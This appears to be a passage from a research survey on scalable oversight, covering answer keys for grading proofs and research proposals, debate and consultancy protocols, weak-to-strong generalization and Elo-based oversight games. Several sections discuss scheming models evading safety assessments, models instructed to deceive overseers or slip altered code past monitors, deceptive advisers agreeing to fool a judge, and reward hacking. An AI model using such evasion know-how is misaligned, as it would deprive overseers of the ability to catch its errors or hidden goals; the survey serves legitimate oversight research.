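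If the same share of the test labels is wrong, then about 43 of the 100 proofs labelled incorrect have the error marked in the wrong place or contain no error. A perfect judge would then score only about 78 per cent. The commercial models score in this range, so their scores may reflect label errors more than the models' remaining mistakes. The estimate is rough because the auditor is also a model and the samples were small.

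*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar problem with a system that uses Lean to check students' proofs. Experts judged 56 of the proofs fully correct. The system reported an error in 11 of these and marked another four as incomplete.

Lean may reject a step only because it was hard to translate, so an experimenter should have people check a sample of the rejected steps before using those steps to score judges. If a step makes a false claim, Lean may be able to prove it false, which is much stronger evidence of an error than a rejection. This doesn't work for a claim that is true but unjustified.

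Lean may accept a step without testing the reasoning in the prose. *FaithSieve* (2026) warns that the formal check may concern a different inference, or a claim with a slightly different meaning. Suppose a proof argues that 91 is not prime because it ends in 1. Lean can confirm that 91 is not prime, since it is 7 × 13, but the reason in the proof is wrong. The formal steps must follow the written argument closely for the key to label its reasoning correctly.

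### Grading olympiad proofs

Examiners' marking schemes are another source of ground truth. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in model solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which gave them 48 solutions worth between 0 and 7 points each. They measured agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Large differences in grades count much more than small ones on this scale.

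Two experts reached an agreement of 0.76, and their grades were within one point of each other 85 per cent of the time. Models that had a reference solution and the marking scheme stayed below 0.70 in their agreement with the experts. Without those aids, the best model reached only 0.53, and it had to work out what a correct proof would look like as well as decide how far the student's attempt fell short.

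An oversight experiment should withhold the reference solution and marking scheme from the judge. The experimenter needs them to establish the right grade, but a judge who has them is no longer supervising work that is too hard to check. With 0.53 as the floor and 0.76 as the ceiling, a protocol that raised a model judge's agreement to 0.65 would recover about half the gap. But 48 solutions to six problems are too few for a precise estimate.

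Giving the judge a reference solution can also remove the difference between weak and strong judges. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three cheap models grade 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, with a correct proof and a marking scheme to work from. On pass or fail decisions, two of the three were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a problem for an experiment that needs a weak judge.

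The cheap judges accepted some bad proofs even when given the reference proof. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel tried accepting a proof only if all three judges passed it. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs accepted under this rule. A majority vote accepted 91 per cent of the proofs that human graders had passed, but they had failed a larger share of the proofs it accepted.

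Ospanov and colleagues also tried a procedure that resembles debate. A model writes an argument for each of the eight possible grades and then rates how fair each argument is, returning more often to the grades that look promising. The table shows how closely this procedure, a single attempt, and the most common grade in 16 attempts each agree with the experts. All the models had the reference solution and the marking scheme.

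| Model | One attempt | Most common of 16 | Arguing for each grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

In a single attempt, Gemini gave grades that were 1.35 points too high on average. Arguing for each grade reduced this excess to 0.34 points. Repeated attempts alone barely changed its grades, so the arguments for lower grades probably helped. But the procedure requires a correct solution, which the judge could compare with every argument. Testing whether arguments help a judge that has only the problem and the student's proof would require a separate experiment, with the reference solution hidden from both the judge and the model making the arguments.

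## Summaries and research judgement, where no answer key exists

An examiner can write a marking scheme for an olympiad proof, but nobody can write one that covers every good summary of a novel or every good plan for an experiment. Cotra wanted oversight research to use fuzzy tasks like these because they resemble the work people will need to supervise. Experimenters who use them need a source of ground truth other than an answer key.

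### Summaries

To judge a summary of a novel properly, a rater has to read the novel first, which takes many hours. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Raters compared each summary only with the text it summarised, so they could help train the model without reading the book.

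Wu and colleagues tested the result by having people read 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and rate summaries of them. For about 5 per cent of the books, the model's summaries were as good as those written by people. Many of the model's summaries read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

Splitting up the book also hides some mistakes. Suppose the summary of an early chapter leaves out a minor character who later turns out to be the murderer. The person judging that summary has no reason to object, and the person judging the next level of summaries never sees the name. Only somebody who has read the whole book can notice the omission.

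Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), also at OpenAI, used shorter texts that people could read themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a model wrote critiques of summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques helped with accidental mistakes by both models and human writers, and with summaries that people had written to mislead.

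The misleading summaries came with a partial answer key, since the writers knew what they had falsified. For the accidental mistakes, the evidence that a flaw was real was a person's judgement. People may too easily accept a confident complaint they have just read, as reviewers sometimes did with CriticGPT's invented bugs, so a higher count of flaws is weaker evidence than a higher score against known answers.

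Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could recognise a flawed summary with how well it could explain the flaw. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they could not or did not include in their critiques. A judge therefore can't assume a summary is sound just because the critic found nothing wrong with it. Researchers can measure the gap between recognising and explaining flaws only where they know which summaries are flawed, so it is easy to miss on a task without an answer key.

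### How disagreement limits an experiment

Suppose that one of two summaries really is better, and that two raters each pick it with probability *a*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Raters who are right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of pairs. Raters who are right 70 per cent of the time agree on only 58 per cent, not much more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

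If an experimenter uses one such rater's choices as the answer key, a perfect judge scores only 70 per cent. When 30 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, measured differences between protocols also shrink, as they do with faulty tests for code. A real improvement of ten points looks like four, and the experiment has to be several times larger to detect it.

A majority vote removes only the mistakes that raters don't share. If every rater prefers the longer summary, they will agree perfectly, and the labels will measure length. The formula would then wrongly put the raters' accuracy at 100%. High agreement can come from accuracy or from a shared bias, though low agreement is still a clear warning about the labels.

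### Errors that reviewers share

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this worry to a plan in which AI agents take over more and more alignment research. Each generation of agents would help assess whether the next is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argues that their assessments could still be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

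Researchers cannot safely deploy a dangerous model and wait to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it tells them about the model they care about. People can be wrong about such questions for a long time. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. Later experiments exposed that mistake, but developers might release a model before anyone runs the experiment that would have shown the problem with it.

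AI agents could make this worse. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the mistakes that remain are ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

A set of correct studies can also support a wrong conclusion. Suppose a harmless model always passes a certain kind of test and a scheming model passes half the time. If a model initially seems equally likely to be harmless or scheming, and it passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would let a scheming model pass them all. The probability that the model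 is scheming is then about 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the paper argues that real studies will share assumptions because the same models will carry them out using similar methods.

This is a problem for oversight methods that split a question into parts. One part of a safety assessment might be deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the new agent. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Splitting still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the paper calls it an open question how far this holds for alignment research.

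Even if people judge every part correctly, someone still has to combine the results. In the original form of debate, the parts make up a deductive argument, so a judge who finds one faulty step can reject the whole argument. In the invented example above, all ten test reports could be accurate, and the mistake would be treating them as independent. A testbed of questions with short, separate answers would never show whether a protocol can catch this kind of mistake.

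### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to collect reliable labels for one such task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions.

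Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant a proposal was no better than typical output from a language model, and 5 meant it could have come from a full-time safety researcher. Four people scored each proposal independently. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

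Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other discussion pair, then kept only the preferences that looked most reliable.

| Preferences checked | Agreement with researchers outside the discussion |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% (fewer than 20 comparisons) |
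| Final benchmark, including proposals for different questions | 77% |

The first figure is barely better than chance. The formula above gives that figure for researchers who pick the better proposal 62 per cent of the time. Discussion alone did not solve the problem, because agreement stayed around chance when confidence was weak or medium. Only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion started from a strongly confident judgement.

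To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each pair's label is the preference of one strongly confident researcher.

The 77 per cent estimate is indirect. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone in the opposing discussion pair and compared the two scores. They think this slightly underestimates agreement, because people use the scale differently. A more common measure, which requires one other person to have scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the 92 proposal pairs.

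These filters make the labels more trustworthy, but they also remove most of the hard cases. Researchers must often choose between two real proposals that seem about equally good, and TASTE leaves those pairs out. A model could do well on the benchmark and still be of little use for close decisions.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used language models to sort the reasons for disagreement.

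| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
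| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreadings and overlooked earlier work account for about a quarter of the disagreements, and a good critique could correct either. Different expectations about results are harder to resolve, because the researchers might have to run the experiment to find out who is right. When people weigh novelty and feasibility differently, there may be no fact that settles the disagreement. An oversight experiment that used all these disagreements as test cases would therefore mark some judges wrong for having different priorities.

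Asking judges separate questions would be more informative. For instance, they could say whether somebody has already done the proposed work, predict the result, and only then give an overall preference. An experimenter could check the first answer by searching the literature and the second by running the study.

### How models did

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent of the labels, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for researchers. Other models scored as low as 41 per cent. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so even the best score is only just distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 48 per cent when it did little reasoning before answering, which suggests that more reasoning helped.

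Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Part of the models' difficulty seems to come from the set-up. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Judging by its overall score, it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs. A poor score may therefore mean that a model applied the wrong standard, not that it cannot recognise good research.

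The comparison with people is also uneven. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter noted that the researchers could talk to each other before giving their final scores but the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. That seems right, since they had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for each set of 15 proposals. Judging a four-month project carefully would normally take longer.

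TASTE tests models as judges of research, but an experimenter could also use it to test an oversight protocol. People without research experience would choose between the proposals with the help of a model's critiques. This use has two problems. First, a model that agrees with the labels 60 per cent of the time can give little help. Second, the benchmark has too few pairs. If a protocol raised accuracy from 60 per cent to 68.5 per cent, halfway to 77, an experiment would need about 500 independent judgements in each condition to detect the improvement reliably. The benchmark has fewer than a fifth as many pairs, and they are not independent, because many of them share a proposal.

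### Research with a measurable result

Other researchers avoid disputes about quality by choosing problems where they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

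The experimenters could establish this by comparing scores, without asking anyone which idea looked more promising. But people first had to decide that the scores were good measures of deception and sycophancy, and that a fix for a small model was worth having. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes fuzzy judgements of this kind.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also uses measurable results, but to study judgement more directly. In eight AI research tasks, the model being tested decides which experiments to run and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent does the programming. Without this separation, a model with good ideas might fail because of bad code. Sherburn compares how much computing time models and human experts need to reach the same score.

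On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is compatible with the poor results on TASTE. In TasteVal, the model receives a fixed problem and learns from each experiment before choosing the next, while in TASTE it must judge, without experimental feedback, whether a problem and a plan are worth pursuing.

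The results also depend heavily on the measure. The best models' performance has been doubling about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency. Their final scores have a doubling time of 14.6 months, and progress on that measure has not sped up.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar difference in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A testbed that supplies the question therefore won't test the part of research where models seem weakest. One of TASTE's creators expects benchmarks with clear scores to keep improving models' judgement on measurable problems, but is unsure how much of this will carry over to problems where nobody can measure success.

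### Substitutes for an answer key

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recommends two kinds of stand-in task. The first is easy for an expert to judge but hard for a non-expert, as in the usual sandwiching design. The second comes from completed research too recent to be in the model's training data. The paper also suggests a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The ground truth for these comes from expert agreement, later results and the planted errors, respectively.

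Expert agreement is the easiest substitute for an answer key to collect, but experts often share preferences that have little to do with quality. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Two such raters may therefore agree that a proposal is poor just because it is unusual.

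A model that learns to predict such ratings will learn the preference for familiar ideas along with any real insight. Evans reports that a fairly small model trained on the ratings came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. Such a model would be useful for predicting what reviewers will say, but its consistency would be weak evidence that it can pick out the best science. In TASTE, models that saw examples of researchers' earlier choices often just checked which techniques a particular person liked, which hints at the same problem.

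An experimenter can reduce this risk by recruiting experts who disagree about method. A proposal that both a critic and a supporter of a technique consider sound is a safer test case than one that two supporters like. Fewer proposals will meet this standard, though, and the experts may still share their field's assumptions. Sandwiching on expert labels can show that non-experts have reached the experts' level, but not whether a protocol would have corrected a mistake that the experts also make.

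An experimenter who plants flaws knows what they are and can count how many a judge finds. But planted bugs in code turned out to differ from natural ones, and the difference is probably greater in research. An agent told to hide an error produces one that it recognises, but the most worrying mistakes in an automated safety assessment are those that neither the agent nor the reviewer recognises.

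Research papers also contain mistakes that nobody planted. If a judge finds one, it will count as a false alarm because it isn't in the answer key, so the better judge may get the lower score. Experts could examine every objection that doesn't match a planted flaw, but this makes the experiment expensive and brings back the problem of disagreement between experts. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing papers whose results other groups have reproduced, since these are less likely to contain serious mistakes of their own.

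Later outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion at the time of the experiment, but they can measure the wrong thing. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly a paper will collect citations, and acknowledges that this is probably a flawed measure of good research. A paper on a fashionable topic may collect citations faster than a better paper on a neglected one.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader outcome. It gives models the research literature up to 2025, asks for proposals, and compares these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. Models did about as well as people at anticipating the broad directions of a field, but much worse at anticipating specific approaches. The comparison treats the field's own choices as correct, so a proposal for an excellent experiment would score badly if nobody ran it in 2026, even if it was just ahead of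 its time.

Outcomes are generally a limited way to judge research choices, because if researchers choose one of two projects and it succeeds, nobody learns whether the other would have succeeded too. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking for predictions about a particular study. A judge might read the description of a recent experiment and say, with or without help from a debate, which of two methods worked better. The published result, if reliable, is the right answer. This tests whether people can predict results, which was behind many of the disagreements in TASTE, but not whether they can judge if the experiment was worth doing.

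The model must not already know the result. To check this, a commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggests giving the model only a paper's title and list of authors, and asking it to recall as much as it can. Giving the same prompt to a model trained before the paper appeared shows how much a model can guess from these details alone. If the newer model recalls much more, it has probably seen the paper. As developers release new models, the experimenter has to keep replacing old papers with more recent ones.

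The most important outcomes in alignment research are also the least available. Developers can find out whether a training method made a small model more honest, but they have to decide whether to release a highly capable model before they can learn whether it was scheming. The completed studies an experimenter can use are therefore mostly about weaker models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch.

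### When people do not yet know what they want

All these substitutes assume that someone has settled what counts as a good answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael argues that even perfect oversight of truthfulness would not settle this. A supervisor can check whether a system followed an instruction, but the instruction may not express what the person wanted, which may itself differ from what they would want after careful thought.

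Debate cannot easily fill these gaps, because debaters need to know what a person values before they can tell which arguments are relevant. People value different things, so one debater trained for everybody would not be enough. Having the user judge the debate helps only if the user already has a good idea of their own aims.

Michael proposes an experiment called specification sandwiching. A person first writes a description of what they want at the moment, which they may not have thought through. An AI system helps them reflect on it, and they revise both their aims and the description. Another system then carries out the revised description under an oversight protocol. The person looks back and judges whether the new description is better than the old one, whereas in ordinary sandwiching experts judge whether a non-expert reached the right answer.

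Someone might ask for help finding a flat close to work, then realise, after some questions about how they spend their evenings, that they care more about quiet and ask for a flat farther out. If they still think so later, the conversation probably helped, although a persuasive system could have talked them into the same change, and they might be just as pleased with it. When an audience member asked how to get ground truth for such an experiment, Michael accepted that people can be manipulated into approving of a change. The hope is to work out when people's later judgements are reliable and restrict the process to those cases.

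The experimenter could test how serious the problem is by having some systems help people reflect and, as a control, having others steer people towards a description chosen at random. If both groups were equally satisfied with their new descriptions, satisfaction would be useless as ground truth. The experimenter could also ask everyone again after several months, or after a conversation with a system that argues for their original view. A preference that persists through both is better evidence, although some people will have changed their minds for unrelated reasons.

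The experiment on requirements documents for websites avoided this difficulty because its simulated users had fixed wishes. Specification sandwiching is meant to test whether people's wishes improve, so the experimenter has to decide before collecting data what counts as an improvement.

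## The same methods compared across tasks

Most of the experiments described so far used one or two kinds of task, and they differed in their models, judges and rules. In 2024, debate helped judges who could not see the story they were asked about. In 2026, it did nothing for some pairs of models on programming problems. The task is only one possible reason for the difference. To learn whether results on one task predict results on another, researchers have to run the same method on several tasks with the same models.

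### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the broadest comparison of this kind. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets, reduced each question to one right and one wrong answer, and divided the datasets into three groups.

| Group | Datasets | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA with an expert's explanation | The question, the two answers and any passages the debaters quote |
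| Closed | MMLU; TruthfulQA; GPQA; GSM8K (school mathematics); PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) | Everything the debaters see |
| Multimodal | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Everything the debaters see |

In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as judges. Of these judges, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images.

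Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. Consultancy is easy to beat, so the table compares debate against a judge who answers the question alone.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

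On the questions with images, there was no clear difference either. Even where debate helped, judges did better when they could read the article themselves.

Kenton and colleagues put little weight on two of the judges when no article was hidden. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so debate had no capability gap to close. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. If debate had no effect, a difference as large as GPT-3.5's would occur by chance about 4% of the time. One such result among several comparisons is weak evidence, so the benefit without a hidden article was small at best.

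The judges may have been part of the problem. Developers train and select models largely for how well they answer questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are unfamiliar with judging debates. Training them to judge might therefore help. Arnesen and colleagues had to train their judge before it stopped agreeing with most consultants.

### What else failed to carry over

Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues repeated this test with five debaters of differing skill. On the tasks with a hidden article, stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate, but by less. On the closed tasks, accuracy hardly depended on who was debating, perhaps because judges who can see everything rely less on the debaters.

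The causes of failure also differed between tasks. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates on closed tasks in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In six of the 12 from TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. A better judge would fix most of the PrOntoQA failures, but fixing many of the TruthfulQA failures would require better questions.

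Even the ranking of two protocols can depend on how hard the task is. In a second set of comparisons, the consultant defended whichever answer it believed. In debate, one side also defended the answer it believed, and the other had to oppose it. The model chose the right answer on 88 per cent of the extractive questions, 84 per cent of the closed ones and 71 per cent of those with images. Judges found consultants about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. In debate, judges noticed wrong answers much more often but also rejected more of the right ones.

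Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict at these invented rates:

| | Model chose the right answer | Model chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 90% | 20% |
| Debate | 80% | 50% |

If the model is right on 88 per cent of questions, the judge's overall accuracy is 82 per cent with consultancy and 76 per cent with debate. If the model is right on 71 per cent, the judge's accuracy is 70 per cent with consultancy and 71 per cent with debate. Consultancy is more accurate on the easier task and debate is slightly more accurate on the harder one, although neither protocol has changed. For training, the second column may matter more than the average, because a judge who approves wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

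Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds of debate were no better than one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that this depends on the judge. In that study, which used the judge's verdicts to train models, letting the first speaker reply to a critique brought no benefit with a normal judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, a critique helped and adding a reply helped further. The judge could no longer solve the problems itself, so it had to rely on what the debaters had written.

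### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared tasks for a different approach to oversight. Debate tries to improve the supervisor's verdicts. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead asked whether a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's flawed verdicts would do better than the supervisor. Their method has three steps:

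1. Train a small model on the right answers and have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the floor.
2. Train a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the right answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues used the accuracies of these three models, all from the GPT-4 family, to calculate the gap recovered on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and the task of predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer. Models trained for this last task are called reward models, and OpenAI uses them in RLHF.

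| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | As the large model grows | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest models | Rises | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero to over 40%, depending on the supervisor | Falls | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Stays low | First training the large model on the replies without the preferences |

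The approach works fairly well on the language datasets and improves with scale. On the chess puzzles it does not improve with scale, and on reward modelling it neither works well nor improves with scale. Testing only the language datasets would therefore have given a misleading picture of the approach. Reward modelling is the only one of the three tasks that developers use to supervise chatbots.

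The remedies did not transfer well between tasks either. Rewarding confidence raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent when the supervisor was smallest and the student largest. Passing labels up through intermediate models helped with chess, but early trials showed only small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modelling.

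Burns and colleagues do not know why results were so much better on the language datasets. One possible reason is that the large models had already seen similar questions in their original training. On many of these datasets, the largest models did about as well after seeing five examples as after full training, so even flawed labels may be enough to show them what the task is. A superhuman model's most important abilities may not appear in any text that people have written, which would make them harder to draw out. Another possible reason is that the small model's errors are unusually easy for the large models to ignore. Future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may learn to copy human mistakes.

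In a follow-up, the research group EleutherAI tested several changes, and only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude searched for better methods. Their most effective method, developed on chat preferences, recovered 94 per cent of the gap in checking mathematics but only 47 per cent in checking code. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the gains disappeared in production.

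In that experiment, Anthropic chose a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with four billion because the gap between them was wide, the weak model still did better than guessing, and each training run took under two hours. These conditions suit fast research, but methods tuned on one pair of models may depend on that pair as much as on the task.

### Oversight games and Elo ratings

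Accuracy figures describe particular pairings of models, but developers also want to know what happens as the capability gap between supervisor and model widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this with four games: a party game with secret roles, a debate, a search for deliberately altered code, and a role-played scenario in which one model monitors another. In each game, one side acts as overseer (the judge, in the debate) and the other tries to defeat the oversight.

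They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseen model's rating is *d* points higher than the overseer's, then

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and about 9 per cent of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as the overseen side, and compared these with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. The slope shows how much a model's rating in each role rises for each extra point of general rating. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched when their models are equally capable, and the overseen model then gains 400 points in general rating. If the slope for the overseen role is 1, its rating in the game also rises by 400 points, and the overseer's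 chance of winning falls from 50 to 9 per cent. If the slope is 0.5, its rating in the game rises by 200 points and the overseer's chance falls to 24 per cent. If the slope is zero, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

The slopes differed a lot between games. In debates on TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In the code game, more capable models improved more at making alterations than at detecting them. This difference reflected programming skill more than skill at deception. The stronger models more often produced alterations that worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect.

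Debate results also depended on the dataset. The pattern on QuALITY and PrOntoQA was similar to that on TruthfulQA, but more capable judges did hardly any better on BoolQ. One reason may be that models already know many of the facts BoolQ asks about, as Kenton and colleagues point out. They recommend BoolQ only as a quick first check of a new set-up.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated chance that every step succeeds was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 for the party game, 10.0 for code and 9.4 for the role-played scenario. The debate figure is less impressive than it seems, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas someone playing at random almost never wins the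 other games.

Ratings let researchers estimate the result for two models that were never matched against each other, and see whether a change comes from the overseer or from the model it oversees. But the estimates assume that the trends continue in a straight line. Engels and colleagues expect a trend to flatten once players have mastered a game, as in noughts and crosses, where perfect players always draw.

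The games also leave out much of what makes oversight difficult. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and a model that describes a clever plan in a role-play might not be able to carry it out. Most of the code changes only had to get past automated tests and one model, and people often found them obvious. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing set-ups but poor forecasts of real failure rates.

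### When the judge reverses the ranking

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with a cooperative alternative, in which two advisers who disagree look for the crux, the claim or step that divides them. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides.

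The questions came from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, and SuperGPQA, a larger collection of graduate-level questions in 285 fields. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which one adviser started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. GPT-4o-mini and the small model Gemma 3 4B were the judges. The table gives average accuracy across datasets and judges. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate argument from each adviser.

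| Advisers | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Cooperative discussion | Stronger adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

Across both pairs, judges averaged 62.1 per cent with the cooperative protocol and 49.2 per cent with debate. Choosing between the two advisers at random would have scored 50 per cent, so debate gave these judges almost no help in deciding which adviser to believe.

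For GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a more capable judge and ranked the three judges on each dataset by how well they did alone. The weakest judges were 6.3 points more accurate with cooperation than with debate, but the middle and strongest judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points more accurate with debate. Jiang and colleagues think that capable judges can learn something from the conflict, while weak ones can more easily check an agreed answer.

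But the weak judges probably did very little checking. GPT-4o-mini accepted the advisers' shared conclusion in 605 of the 607 cases where they reached one. In practice the advisers settled the question between themselves, so the result depended mainly on how well they recognised their own mistakes. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the judge would have done better by always following Claude, but with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, cooperation was better than either adviser alone.

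Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. The protocol is therefore promising for exam questions where models make ordinary mistakes, but the experiment does not show how it would work with deceptive models. Agreement between two deceptive models would be no evidence that they were right, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would not notice the problem.

The result does fit the evidence in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that argument helps only judges who can use it.

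Replacing human judges with models can also change the result. Carro and colleagues had groups of judges read the same debates and then vote or discuss. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent afterwards. When the judges were models, none of the group methods significantly improved accuracy, even in larger groups. A researcher who tested these methods on models first would probably have abandoned weighted voting, even though it helps people.

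### What a higher score means

Researchers also disagree about whether the usual scores measure progress in oversight. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks that researchers present as measures of safety simply track how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, using the single combination of results from 12 common benchmarks that best separated the models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

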